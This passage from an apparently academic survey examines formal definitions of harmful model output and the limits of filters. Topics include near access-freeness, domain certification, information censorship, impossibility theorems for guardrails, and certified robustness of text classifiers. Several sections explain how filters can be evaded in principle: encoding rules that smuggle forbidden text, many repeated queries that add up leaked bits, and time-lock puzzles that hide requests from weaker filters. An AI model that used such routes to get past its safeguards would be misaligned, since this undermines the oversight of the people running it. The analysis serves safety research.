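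*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that closeness to a safe model is both too strict and too lenient as a test of infringement. It is too strict because copyright protects only original expression. Authors may use the ideas and facts in a protected work, and may sometimes quote or parody it, so the law permits much influence that the test would limit. It is too lenient because a model that was not trained on a protected work may have been trained on another work that copied from it.

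The objection that the comparison is too lenient is more serious for weapons. Thousands of documents may describe parts of the same procedure, and a reference model trained without one of them can still learn the procedure from the others. A developer would have to remove the whole topic from the training data at once.

Another difference is that copyright protects wording, not ideas, while a dangerous procedure is still dangerous when reworded. Vyas and colleagues note that a few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe copyright, because very short phrases have no protection. But three bits are enough to identify which of eight methods works. A value of k that is harmless for novels could therefore be far too large for laboratory advice.

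### Proofs that the definition permits copying

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses a single prompt. Suppose the training program builds a table that lists each work under a description of its ideas, and the trained model prints the work whenever a prompt matches the description. The data are split, and q₁ is trained on the part that contains the work, q₂ on the other part. Given a matching prompt, q₁ prints the work with certainty, while q₂ gives it a tiny probability, say 2^−1000. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each text and rescales the results. Since q₁ gives every other text a probability of zero, the combined model also prints the work with certainty. In Cohen's illustration, a prompt that lists only the themes of a Dr. Seuss book returns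 the book.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which lets k vary from prompt to prompt. For the prompt that matters, k is 1,000 bits, so the bound is useless.

Cohen's other proof keeps k small for every prompt and uses many prompts. Suppose the reference model answers every question with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. Setting k = 0.1 allows the real model to give the correct bit of a secret text with probability 0.5 × 2^0.1, or about 53.6%. One answer reveals almost nothing, but if the user asks 2,000 times, the majority answer is right about 99.9% of the time. The user can repeat this for every bit of the text.

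The proofs show that near access-freeness does not rule out either model, so it cannot serve as a guarantee on its own. No sensible developer would build either one, and Cohen accepts that the definition may be useful in many natural settings. Its weakness over many prompts matters more for weapons than for copyright, because an attacker will ask as many questions as the provider allows.

Cohen also reports an objection from the legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that you can't defend copying a work by showing that you could have copied it from somewhere else. Availability elsewhere does matter for uplift, because a model's answer adds nothing if a search engine would have given the person the same page.

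### Comparing users in a clean room

Cohen's replacement compares what a user finally produces, after any number of prompts. It is named after the "clean room" in which engineers rebuild a product from a description without seeing the original. In Cohen's version, the user works with a model whose training data contained neither a certain protected work nor anything derived from it. If, for every protected work, the user's chance of copying it in this setting is at most β, then the user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model must be at most κ.

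Differentially private training achieves this if no two training items derive from the same protected work, a condition Cohen calls "golden". With W protected works in the data,

κ = (e^ε × W + 1) × β + W × δ.

For ε = 5, δ = 0 and 200,000 works, β is multiplied by about 30 million, so the user's own chance of accidental copying would have to be about three in a billion to keep the risk at 10%. Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody can check this. He calls the result mostly theoretical. He thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a general model from scratch is hopeless.

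This definition resembles the limit on uplift more closely than near access-freeness does, because it compares the same person in two situations. But it protects people who are trying not to copy, whereas an attacker is trying to succeed. The differential privacy inequality behind it holds whatever the user intends, so it would also limit what an attacker gains from a single hazardous document. For material spread over many documents, the limit grows exponentially with their number.

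### Domain certification

A company that runs a chatbot for medical questions may not need a definition of harm, if it can prove that the chatbot rarely talks about anything else. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a method for this. Their reference model is a small "guide" model G, which they train from scratch on text from the permitted domain. A larger general model L writes the answers. The algorithm, called VALID, works as follows:

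1. L draws an answer y, which is N tokens long, to the prompt x.
2. G computes the probability of y without seeing x.
3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise L draws again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

The system returns y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so each attempt produces y with at most that probability. Since there are at most T attempts, the complete system M satisfies

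M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The right-hand side does not contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including any that an attacker invents later. Certificates based on perturbation sets cover only prompts near a given prompt. If an attacker raises L's probability of writing a forbidden answer, the ratio in step 3 also rises, which makes rejection more likely.

If G assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a 20-token answer, then G(y) is 10^−40. With k = 2 and T = 1, 2^(kN) is 2^40, or about 10^12, so the system produces this exact string with probability at most about 10^−28.

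But an attacker doesn't need that exact string. Suppose 10^30 paraphrases have the same meaning and the same bound. The bounds add up to about 110. Since no probability exceeds 1, this sum doesn't limit the chance that the system conveys the forbidden message.

Whether the sum is informative depends on the number of paraphrases. In this example, each token contributes a factor of 4 × 0.01, or 0.04, so the sum stays below 1 with fewer than 25 interchangeable options per position. With five options, the sum is about 10^−14.

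The same point can be made with G(F), the guide model's total probability of writing any forbidden answer of length N. Summing the bound over those answers gives 2^(kN) × T × G(F). For 20 tokens with k = 2 and T = 1, this is informative only if G(F) is below about 10^−12. For 200 tokens, G(F) would have to be below about 4 × 10^−121. A network trained only on medical text may well be that unlikely to write a 200-token tax-fraud scheme, but someone would have to show that it is.

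Emde and colleagues recognize the problem but say that summing the probabilities of all forbidden answers is impractical, because the set is exponentially large and hard to describe precisely. They therefore consider only the most likely forbidden answer. A system has a domain certificate of ε if no forbidden answer has a probability above ε on any prompt. Since they cannot list all forbidden answers, they check a finite sample.

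They suggest an ε of about 10^−9 for a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one response a year from its sample of forbidden responses. That is low enough for one string, but if the sample contained 10,000 answers, the system could produce forbidden answers about 3,000 times a year without violating the certificate.

### Results in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested three domains:

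- For Shakespeare's plays, L was Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and G had 34 million. The forbidden texts included film reviews and an old Bible.
- For computer science news, L was the same model and G had 109 million parameters. The forbidden texts also included news on other subjects.
- For medical questions, L was Llama-3-8B and G had 184 million parameters. The forbidden texts were questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography.

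With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts, 95% of the sampled forbidden texts in all three domains had a bound below 10^−10. In the medical test, the bound for a typical forbidden answer was about 10^24 times lower than the probability that L gave the answer on an ordinary prompt.

With tighter certificates, the system rejects more good answers. The medical model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. When Emde and colleagues also required the system to accept the correct answer under a certificate of 10^−5, the score fell to 66.7%, and at 10^−10 it fell to 47.7%.

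These are good results for keeping a chatbot on its subject, where the task is to separate topics that use different words, such as geography and medicine. They are weaker evidence about dangerous answers within the subject, because advice on making a toxin may use the same words as advice on treating poisoning by it. Emde and colleagues say that G may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so their method probably cannot align a model with human values.

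Ignoring the prompt also has a drawback, because G gives an answer the same probability whatever the question is. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing tax reports but a terrible one to a question about how often to shower. To address this, Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject in its answer.

The company has to decide what belongs to the domain, which other answers are worth forbidding, and whether its sample of those answers is representative. These decisions are manageable for a model that gives tax advice. A general assistant has to discuss chemistry and biology, so the company would have to train its guide model on those subjects too, using text that leaves out the dangerous parts.

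### Information censorship

The definitions so far limit how often a model says something. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, want to limit what an attacker learns, because answers that are each harmless can add up to a dangerous whole. They imagine an attacker with a malicious question whose correct answer nobody should reveal. Let p_before be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before talking to the model, and p_after the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

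p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the attacker's confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 nats. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02 nats. Glukhov and colleagues multiply by p_after to distinguish these cases, since an attacker whose confidence is still below 1% has little to act on.

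Leakage measures the change in an attacker's confidence in an answer, but uplift also depends on what the attacker can do with that answer. Someone whose confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 gains only about 0.53 nats, yet this person may already have the equipment and need just that one fact.

A mechanism satisfies information censorship if the expected leakage over a given number of questions is at most ε, for every attacker in a chosen collection and every set of questions they might ask. One such mechanism adapts randomized response, the survey method with coin tosses. Let I be the largest expected leakage that a single uncensored answer can cause. The system returns the real answer with probability

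t = ε / I, or 1 if this is larger than 1,

and otherwise returns an empty string, which reveals nothing. The expected leakage is then at most t × I, which is at most ε.

If I is 1.98 nats and the provider allows 0.1, t is about 5%. This rate is based on the worst prompt but applies to every prompt, so a user who asks for a pasta recipe also gets an empty reply about 95% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, if empty replies are worthless, the system's average usefulness falls to exactly t times its former level.

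Over n questions, the leakage is at most n × ε plus a term for dependence between the answers. Even when that term is zero, keeping the total at 0.1 nats over 20 questions requires an ε of 0.005 per question, and at that ε the system would answer one prompt in 400.

A cleverer mechanism could treat recipes and toxins differently, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for every mechanism of this kind. Suppose an honest user also wants to learn the answer to some question. The information the user gains from one reply is at most the sum of three amounts:

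- the permitted leakage, ε;
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain if one already knew the answer to the malicious question;
- the information that makes the attacker more confident in permitted conclusions.

The limit uses the malicious question and attacker that minimize the sum of the last two amounts. If a pharmacist wants to know a lethal dose to prevent overdoses, and a poisoner wants the same number, the second amount is zero. The pharmacist can then learn little more than the poisoner is allowed to. Questions unrelated to anything malicious can still get full answers.

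The theorem makes a familiar conflict precise, but to compute any of its terms, someone must choose which questions count as malicious, which answers count as impermissible, and what to assume attackers believe beforehand. Glukhov and colleagues used a language model as the attacker in their experiments and measured its confidence with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Differential privacy avoids these choices, but it limits only what one person's data reveals.

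### Where a safe reference model would come from

Near access-freeness and domain certification both need a model that lacks the unwanted material. Vyas and colleagues suggest obtaining one by leaving one work out of the training data, splitting the data, using only a small vetted collection, or using only data older than the work. Using only data older than the hazard would not help with weapons that people have known how to make for decades.

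The most direct source is a model whose developers removed hazardous documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword list and a trained classifier to filter out material related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The models lacked much of the hazardous knowledge, kept their unrelated abilities, and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt.

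A developer could use such a model as S, draw answers from a stronger model, and reject any that S is much less likely to give. The inequality at the start of this section would then limit how much more any reader gains from one answer than from using S. But if an attacker pastes half a procedure into the prompt, S may help complete it, and the stronger model may then do so too.

Filtering the documents again relies on a trained classifier to judge what is hazardous. Its task is easier than judging prompts or answers, because few of the people who wrote the documents were trying to evade it, and developers can take months to check its decisions. If it misses a hazardous document, S may learn what the filtering was meant to exclude.

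Comparison also becomes less useful as S improves, because if S is nearly as capable as the stronger model on everything harmless, the developer can simply release S. If S is much weaker, it will give low probabilities to expert answers of every kind, and the test will reject harmless chemistry along with dangerous chemistry. Either way, the comparison assumes that S is safe, and measuring how much S itself helps people cause harm would require trials with people.

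## The case that no set of strings captures a meaning-level property

Anyone who builds a safe reference model has to sort training documents into hazardous and harmless, and a judge has to sort a model's answers the same way. The fifth position is that no fixed sorting of texts can be right. Its supporters draw on theorems about what programs can compute and on an older philosophical argument about what definitions can settle in advance.

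### Rice's theorem

Language models can write programs, and a developer may want to block programs that damage the computer they run on. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies a theorem that Rice published in 1953 about Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory and time. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some but not all programs have. Rice proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

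Rice's original version judges a program by the results it returns, but a program can do damage without ever returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, therefore restate the theorem for actions. The proof is short. Suppose that a perfect checker for harmful programs existed. Given any program e, write a new program that

1. runs e in isolation, so that e cannot affect anything else;
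2. deletes the user's files if e ever finishes.

The new program is harmful exactly when e finishes. The checker could therefore decide whether any given program ever finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can reliably detect harmful programs, and that no algorithm can decide which texts are permitted if some of those texts describe programs. These results limit checkers but don't rule out a definition of harm. For example, a rule against deleting the user's files is clear, and the proof takes the set of programs that violate it as given.

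Glukhov and colleagues also accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to models, which write texts of limited length. In a later version, *Position* (2024), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues still conclude that no algorithm can universally determine whether text is permissible. A theorem about programs does not support that broad a conclusion. If texts have a maximum length, a table of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. Amer and colleagues point out that such a table exists for every length, but for an undecidable policy no algorithm can construct the tables from the length alone.

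Even without a length limit, the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. According to *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish all at once. Type systems, for example, give up completeness, so they reject some safe programs.

Developers can also change the task. If a model writes only programs that finish within a known number of steps, the checker can run them to see what they do. A monitor can also watch a running program and stop it just before it deletes a file. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no mistakes if it observes every action and can stop each one, even though nobody can predict the deletion from the program's text. Monitoring doesn't help when the harm comes from someone reading the model's output, because the monitor would have to judge that output before delivering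 it.

Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for a reader who has unlimited time and memory and carries out exactly any program that a message describes. No algorithm can decide which messages lead this reader to a harmful action. They add that the result applies to a person only if that person follows instructions in this way, and that it is not a theorem about persuasion.

### Readers with unknown decoding rules

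Glukhov and colleagues have a second theorem that does apply to texts of limited length. It concerns encoding rules that turn each string into a different string or leave it alone, and that never turn two strings into the same one, so that a reader who knows the rule can always reverse it. The theorem has three assumptions:

- If a text is forbidden, its encoded form is also forbidden for any reader who can decode it.
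- The model can apply any encoding rule that a user describes to its answer before printing it.
- The reader may know any decoding rule, and the filter cannot tell which.

Under these assumptions, the set of permitted texts is either empty or contains every text.

To prove this, suppose that some strings are permitted and others forbidden. Choose a group of permitted strings and an equally large group of forbidden ones, with as few as one string in each. Since the groups are the same size, some encoding rule pairs each permitted string with a forbidden one. When the model prints a string from the permitted group, that string could encode its forbidden partner, and the reader may know how to decode it. By the first assumption, the printed string is then forbidden, which contradicts its being permitted.

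There are four strings, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden at first. One rule swaps A with D, another swaps B with D, and a third swaps C with D, so all four strings become forbidden.

The proof depends heavily on the step from "the reader may know the rule" to "the string is forbidden", which treats every possible reader as an actual one. If the filter were given the reader's rule, it could sort the strings for that reader without contradiction. Amer and colleagues give the same explanation for why the theorem is consistent with their perfect filters for texts of limited length. Their filters enforce a fixed set of forbidden strings, whereas the theorem's policy depends on what the recipient can decode. The theorem therefore shows that no single set of permitted texts is right for every possible reader, which is a limit on definitions as well as checkers.

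### What the decoder already contains

A rule could turn the word "yes" into a page of dangerous instructions. Someone had to know the page to write the rule, and anyone who has the rule can read the page from it, so receiving the word "yes" adds no information. If the rule assigned eight different pages to eight words, receiving one word would give the reader 3 bits of information: which of the eight pages to use.

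An answer chosen from N possible strings can add at most log₂ N bits to what the reader already has. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is 15.6 bits for one token and 312 bits for 20. The theorem forbids "yes" only because of rules that already contain nearly all the harm, so a definition that counts only what the answer adds, as the limit on uplift does, could permit it. Glukhov and colleagues similarly concede that a reader who knows exactly which permitted pieces to combine into a forbidden text already knows the text.

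This objection does not refute the theorem for long answers. A reader can choose a rule before knowing the forbidden text, and the model, which has the text, can then apply the rule to it and print the resulting string. The rule alone reveals nothing about the text, and the string may reveal nothing to anyone without the rule, but together they give the whole text, like the side information and the database in Dwork and Naor's proof.

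A filter that checks only the output cannot detect this, but one that also checks the prompt may find the user's description of the rule. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not cover filters that check both. Once we count the decoder's own content, the theorem shows that harm can depend on the output combined with what the reader already has.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

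A filter could also fail because recognizing harm takes too much computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. It assumes that harm is defined by a function that gives each output a harmfulness score, but neither the model nor the filter can consult that function.

Their proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. The standard example starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the squaring. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 powers, and 2^10 = 1,024 leaves 4 after division by 60, so the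 answer is 2^4, or 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes. Cryptographers believe that nobody can take the shortcut without knowing the primes, but they have not proved it.

The main theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way to generate prompts that make this model produce harmful outputs, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell those prompts from the innocent ones. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

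The result depends on how much less computing power the filter has than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model runs for t steps and the filter for t^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5 and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter takes a million. The theorem does not rule out a filter that can use as much computation as the model. It also assumes that the filter cannot inspect the model's weights.

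The model in the proof is built to find and solve hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may seem contrived. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues in response that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This argument is good for a regulator who knows nothing about a model's internals, but weaker for a developer who wants to protect a particular model.

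The conference version also reports that two small filters let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known attack prompts. These prompts contained no time-lock puzzles, so the results are not evidence for the theorem.

A second theorem concerns filters that read outputs and holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. To prove it, Ball and colleagues construct a harmfulness function that counts an output as harmful if it contains a certain kind of locked message, which takes exponentially longer to unlock than the model takes to run. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, and they limit their conclusion to filters with less computing power than whoever uses the output.

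This makes the theorem less relevant to plain instructions for a novice. If the novice can understand them without solving a puzzle, a filter doesn't need to solve one either, though it may still misjudge whether they work. The theorem is more relevant to outputs whose consequences take a long time to work out, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Their claim that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment is broader than either theorem, since both theorems concern the worst case and filters with limited computing power.

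### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann doubted that anyone could define empirical terms completely. In "Verifiability" (1945), he imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Our present use of the word "gold" does not settle whether this substance is gold. Waismann called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already disagree about some shades. A more exact rule could settle those disagreements, but no rule can settle every case that might arise.

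H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every such case and have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Until someone brings a toy car to the park, nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for children's play.

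The same problem affects a definition of dangerous advice. Suppose a laboratory technique requires a machine that only a few institutes own. A page describing the technique may be harmless now but dangerous once a company starts selling a cheap version of the machine. The text would be the same, but a set of permitted texts that was right to include it would become wrong. Adding the state of technology to the specification would require a model of the world, and the specification would then share that model's limits.

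Open texture is the most direct objection to writing the property down, but it doesn't make rules useless. Most vehicles are clearly vehicles, and courts can settle the rest as they arise. Some requirements, such as a ban on printing any email address on a fixed list, hardly have the problem. A developer could also revise a specification every few months and prove that the model meets the current version, but the proof would not cover harms that nobody had thought of when writing it. Hart warned that fixing a rule's meaning in advance makes it predictable but also means deciding unforeseen cases blindly, and the same is true of a formal specification.

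### The cost of avoiding a general definition

A developer can avoid defining harm by approving each permitted text individually. Glukhov and colleagues suggest templates, which are fixed sentences with blanks, such as a notice that a named person wants to meet on a certain date. People can check every template, but whatever fills the blanks needs separate protection. This could work for an assistant that only manages email and calendars. A general assistant would have to withhold almost every useful answer, because few would be on the list. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest version is a lookup table and far less useful than current models. Each answer chosen from a list of 1,000 can still convey up to about 10 bits of information, so a strict guarantee would also have to limit the number of answers.

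Defining harm relative to a reader, as information censorship does, removes the contradiction in the theorem about decoding rules. A provider could give a toxicologist an answer that it withholds from others. But if it cannot tell its users apart, it has to treat all of them like the most dangerous one. Suppose 10,000 people ask a question and one of them intends harm. Refusing everyone would deny the answer to 9,999 people with legitimate reasons. If an identity check cleared 90% of those people, about 1,000 would still be refused, and the person who intends harm would get the answer if they passed the check.

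The cautious alternative is to block a larger set that is easier to describe, such as everything about pathogens. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any string and the forbidden set is undecidable, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Those permitted texts may be very rare in practice. Any distribution of answers has more than 99.9% of its probability in some finite set, so a filter that passes the harmless answers in that set and blocks everything else would refuse a useful answer less than once in 1,000 times.

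To build that filter, someone would have to sort the finite set. Suppose a model has about 2 bits of uncertainty at each token of a 20-token answer. A single prompt then has about 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, likely answers. A hundred reviewers who each read 200 answers a day, 250 days a year, would need about 220,000 years to read them. Blocking a whole subject avoids this work but also blocks every useful answer in it, and people still have to judge whether any harmful texts fall outside that subject.

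Amer and colleagues add that refusals can be dangerous too, because a filter may withhold a warning or a remedy. For example, a filter that blocks pages on how a poison works could also block the page a doctor needs to treat a poisoned patient. Their theorem does not show how often filters withhold such information.

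## Whether certified input sets match sameness of meaning

Some people want to enlarge certified input sets, while others think no set of strings captures meaning. They disagree partly about something researchers can measure. Let M(x) be the set of inputs that call for the same answer as x because they mean the same thing, and let B(x) be the perturbation set that a certificate covers. If B(x) contains inputs outside M(x), a classifier that is right about x and passes the check must be wrong about those inputs. The certificate does not cover inputs in M(x) that lie outside B(x), so an attacker can look for mistakes there.

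Nobody can list M(x) for a sentence, so researchers estimate both kinds of mismatch from samples. The clearest evidence that B(x) can be too large comes from pictures of handwritten digits, because people almost always agree on which digit they see.

### Digits that change inside the ball

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for changes to a picture that alter a person's answer but not the network's. Most robustness research looks for small changes that do the opposite. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards. Its last layer has as many numbers as the picture, but only a few of them are used as class scores. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The new picture looked like the second one but received exactly the first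 one's scores for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These changes could be of any size, so they don't contradict any certificate.

Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that a picture's meaning can change inside a norm ball while the network's output stays the same, and that training a network to be robust makes it more vulnerable to such changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, checked this with 40 human evaluators. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained networks to withstand sizeable changes.

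For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a picture of a different digit that closely matched it after a small shift or rotation. It then used that picture to alter the test digit within the ball. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, with an image editor that enforced the same limit. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new digit. The evaluators were reliable, as they all gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

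| Largest change to any pixel | Altered by | People saw a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

With a limit of 0.4, someone can fade part of a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background elsewhere from 0 to 0.4. This is enough to partly erase one digit and faintly draw another.

Other researchers had proved that their network gave the right label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 for at least 87% of test digits. On the program's 100 pictures at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the evaluators on only 63% of those pictures and on 12% of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The proof guarantees the original label on every picture in the ball, including pictures that people now read as another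 digit.

Robust training made this problem worse. People gave new labels to pictures that had been altered by up to 0.3. An ordinary network's labels matched the new ones on 33% of those pictures, while the labels from a network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 matched on none.

These percentages measure how often a deliberate search succeeded, not what share of the ball has changed class. Nearly all images in the ball show the same digit with random speckle. But a certificate covers every image in the ball, so if even a few show another digit, it can hold only if the classifier mislabels them.

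### Why a better distance is hard to find

Choosing a smaller radius does not fix this. Moving a digit a few pixels sideways changes some pixels from 0 to 1, so the distance is 1, even though it is plainly the same digit. A ball of radius 1 contains every possible picture, and a ball small enough to exclude the handmade alterations also excludes most shifted digits. No radius therefore gives a set that contains most of the right pictures and no others.

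The alternative is to measure distance differently. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, every new input can be classified correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

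The same argument applies to a filter for dangerous prompts. A distance that always placed dangerous prompts closer to each other than to harmless ones would itself be a perfect detector of danger, so having one would already solve the problem the certificate was meant to help with.

The result concerns a distance that works for every pair of inputs. It doesn't rule out small sets that contain only rewordings, such as a list of ten sentences that a person has checked. The difficulty arises when researchers also want the sets to include nearly every rewording.

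### Whether substitutes keep the meaning

Three studies examined the sentences that attack programs produce by swapping words. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris and colleagues, 2020) studied two such programs. One was by Alzantot and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues based their substitution lists on it. The swaps often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When Morris and colleagues tightened the programs' similarity limits to fit human judgments, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Much of the classifiers' apparent fragility therefore came from sentences that were not proper rewordings.

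Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined four common ways of choosing substitutes. All four produced a large share of words that were ungrammatical in context or changed the sentence's meaning, and the automatic checks meant to reject such words missed many of them.

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) and concluded that existing attacks would be impractical wherever people read the text. This is weaker evidence about whether the attacks change meaning, because a reader may notice that a sentence is clumsy and still understand it correctly.

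Attack programs search for sentences that fool a classifier, so they may pick bad substitutes more often than random selection. But a certified set contains every combination of the listed substitutes, and small error rates accumulate over many swaps. If each swap independently had a 95% chance of keeping the meaning, a sentence with 20 swaps would keep it only about 36% of the time. Most members of a very large synonym set could then be outside M(x), even if nearly every entry in the lists is reasonable.

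In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had two annotators compare 290 original sentences with altered versions used in verification. The alterations included typos, dropped or reordered words, and rewordings by Vicuna, an open chatbot. One annotator judged that about 88% of the alterations kept the sentence's label, and the other judged that about 85% did, but they often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement on labels was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers rate as below satisfactory.

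In one pair, the original question was whether having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and the altered question was whether it would "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the meanings as very similar but said that the label had changed, because only the original was about the chatbot itself. A certificate therefore needs to reflect whether a difference in meaning changes the right answer for the task, which general similarity of meaning doesn't quite capture.

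### The embedding gap

The remaining question is whether B(x) contains most of M(x). When a proof covers a region of embedding space, it is hard even to say which sentences B(x) contains, because nobody can run the embedding function backwards to list them. This mismatch between regions and real sentences is called the embedding gap. Casadio and colleagues also use the term for cases where the function places sentences with different meanings close together.

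Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" more broadly, to mean the lack of a practical method for connecting proofs about a network with requirements stated in human terms. In their example, a neural network steers a car along a road in a crosswind. The requirement applies when the sensor reading puts the car within 3.25 metres of the road's centre. A formula adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8 before passing it to the network, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. Their software makes this translation automatically, and an engineer can check it by hand. By contrast, the function that embeds a sentence is a large trained network, and no comparable formula converts its vectors back into meanings.

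### Recognizing "are you a robot?"

Casadio and colleagues measured the gap on the task of recognizing when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Several proposed laws would require the chatbot to disclose that it is not. People can ask in many ways, such as "Am I speaking with a person?", and a classifier has to recognize all of them. The researchers used a collection of 6,800 questions. Half either call for disclosure or are ambiguous, and the researchers treated both kinds as questions the classifier must catch. They also tested the recognition of medical questions, which a chatbot might need to decline.

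They turned each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers and trained a small classifier on the vectors. The proofs concern only this classifier and leave out the much larger network that computes the embeddings. They compared two main kinds of region:

- A cube is a norm ball around a sentence's vector, so its shape doesn't depend on language.
- A fitted box encloses the vectors of a sentence and several altered versions of it. It resembles the boxes that Jia and colleagues drew around a word's substitutes, but the researchers first rotate the axes to line up with the directions in which the data vary most.

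The verification rate of a set of regions is the percentage of regions in which a verifier can prove that every point gets the right label. The set's coverage, which the researchers call generalisability, is the percentage of newly altered sentences whose vectors fall inside any of the regions. They measured coverage on 144,500 altered robot questions and 11,209 altered medical ones. The table gives the results for a network without robust training, from the preprint of the same work, *NLP Verification* (2024).

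| Region | Robot: verified | Robot: covered | Medical: verified | Medical: covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes extending 0.005 each way | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes extending 0.05 each way | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes fitted around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The small cubes have an excellent verification rate, but on the medical task they contain just 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. The researchers call such results mathematically sound but of no practical use, and they want every paper on verifying language classifiers to report coverage along with the verification rate.

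### Why small regions verify easily and cover little

A proof for a region also holds for every smaller region inside it, so shrinking a region can only make the requirement easier to meet. Shrinking the region also removes sentences from it, or at best removes none.

The loss is severe because a sentence lies inside a cube only if all 30 of its coordinates are within range. If each coordinate of a reworded sentence had an independent 97% chance of being in range, about 40% of rewordings would fall inside. At 90%, about 4% would. A cube ten times as wide has 10^30 times the volume, and a single point with the wrong label anywhere in that volume would block the proof.

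Fitted boxes do better because they are long in the directions in which rewordings vary and thin in the others. On the medical task, the verifier succeeded on ten times as many of the fitted boxes as of the larger cubes, even though the average fitted box had about 200 times the volume.

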